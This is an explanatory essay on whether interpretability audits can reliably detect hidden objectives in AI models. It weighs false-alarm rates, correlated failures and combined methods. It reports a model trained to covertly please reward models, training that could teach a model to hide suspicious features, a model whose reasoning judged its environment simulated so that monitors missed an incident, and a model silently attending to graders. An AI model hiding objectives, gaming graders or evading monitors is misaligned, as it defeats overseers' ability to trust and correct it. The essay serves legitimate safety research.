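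Controls matter most for positive findings. If tests on new prompts, swaps and comparisons with other features reduced false alarms from 5% to 1%, a finding would raise our belief to 77% instead of 40%. These controls would hardly change what a clean result means. With false alarms at 5%, a clean result would reduce the probability from 10% to 1% only if the detection rate were about 91%.

The prior matters just as much. For an ordinary model with no suspicious behaviour, an auditor might start at 1%. A finding with the original rates would then raise the probability to only 5.7%, so the sensible response would be more testing. By contrast, the researchers had themselves put the objective into the model trained to please reward models. The graphs helped them understand how it worked, but could hardly make them more certain that the model had been trained to pursue it.

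### Why more graphs may not help much

Repeating an audit in 20 different contexts does not produce 20 independent results, because the audits can all fail for the same reason. If the dictionary has no feature for the brand, for example, all 20 will miss it. If the results were independent, 20 clean ones would reduce the probability of an objective from 10% to about 1 in 4,000. At the other extreme, if the audits always succeed or fail together, 20 clean results provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 7.6%.

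Running more audits also produces more false alarms. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 audits is 64%, so an auditor who searched 20 contexts and reported only the most suspicious graph would have learned very little. Even if detections were also independent, so that at least one audit would almost certainly find a real objective, one or more findings would raise the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to only about 15%. The auditor should decide beforehand how many contexts must point to the same objective, and also report the contexts that don't.

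Combining methods gives stronger evidence if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a graph implicates the brand features. In a separate test, the auditor tells the assistant that its praise now drives customers to a rival, and the assistant stops praising the brand. If this result is five times as likely with a real objective as without one, and independent of the graph's errors, the two findings together raise the probability from 10% to 77%. A second finding from the same dictionary would add less, because one misleading feature could produce both findings.

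### Can interpretability reliably find deception?

Researchers disagree about how far better methods can improve these numbers. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the original transcoder paper, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception in AI systems. The limits of attribution graphs considerably support this view. A clean result can justify trusting a powerful model only if the method has a very high detection rate, and no published work on attribution graphs comes close to demonstrating one.

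Training may also make the problem worse. If developers reward a model for keeping suspicious features inactive, it could learn to behave the same way without using those features. Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal, although it sometimes fixed training problems that the features had revealed. Even this indirect use could favour problems that the features don't reveal, though much more weakly.

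More optimistic researchers think today's case studies could lead to useful audits. Sheshadri and colleagues think sparse autoencoders could help even when nobody has trained them on the model being audited, and they especially encourage testing new internal methods on their replication. They also report that methods from the original blind audit informed later audits of production models. On this view, a tool that misses many problems is still worth having if it finds some that other tools miss.

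The best argument for continuing with internal methods is that written reasoning can be unreliable evidence in the cases that matter most. Anthropic found that new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, natural language autoencoders indicated that the model was thinking about a grader when neither the prompt nor its own text mentioned one. Anthropic does not yet trust the exact rate, and these autoencoders can produce false claims, but nobody could have found such a pattern by reading the text alone.

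A sceptic can accept all this and still refuse to treat a clean internal audit as proof of safety. Much of the disagreement is about what the audit is for. If a graph suggests that the brand features caused a recommendation, the auditor can test that claim, and a mistake wastes some time. The evidence supports this use much better than it supports citing the absence of such graphs as a reason to give the assistant control of a company's purchasing, where a mistake could be very expensive.

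More blind audits would narrow the dispute. Several teams could examine models with different hidden objectives and models with none, with only some teams allowed to use attribution graphs. Measuring false alarms would require many models with no hidden objective. If a team examined 20 of them without a false alarm, its true false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.
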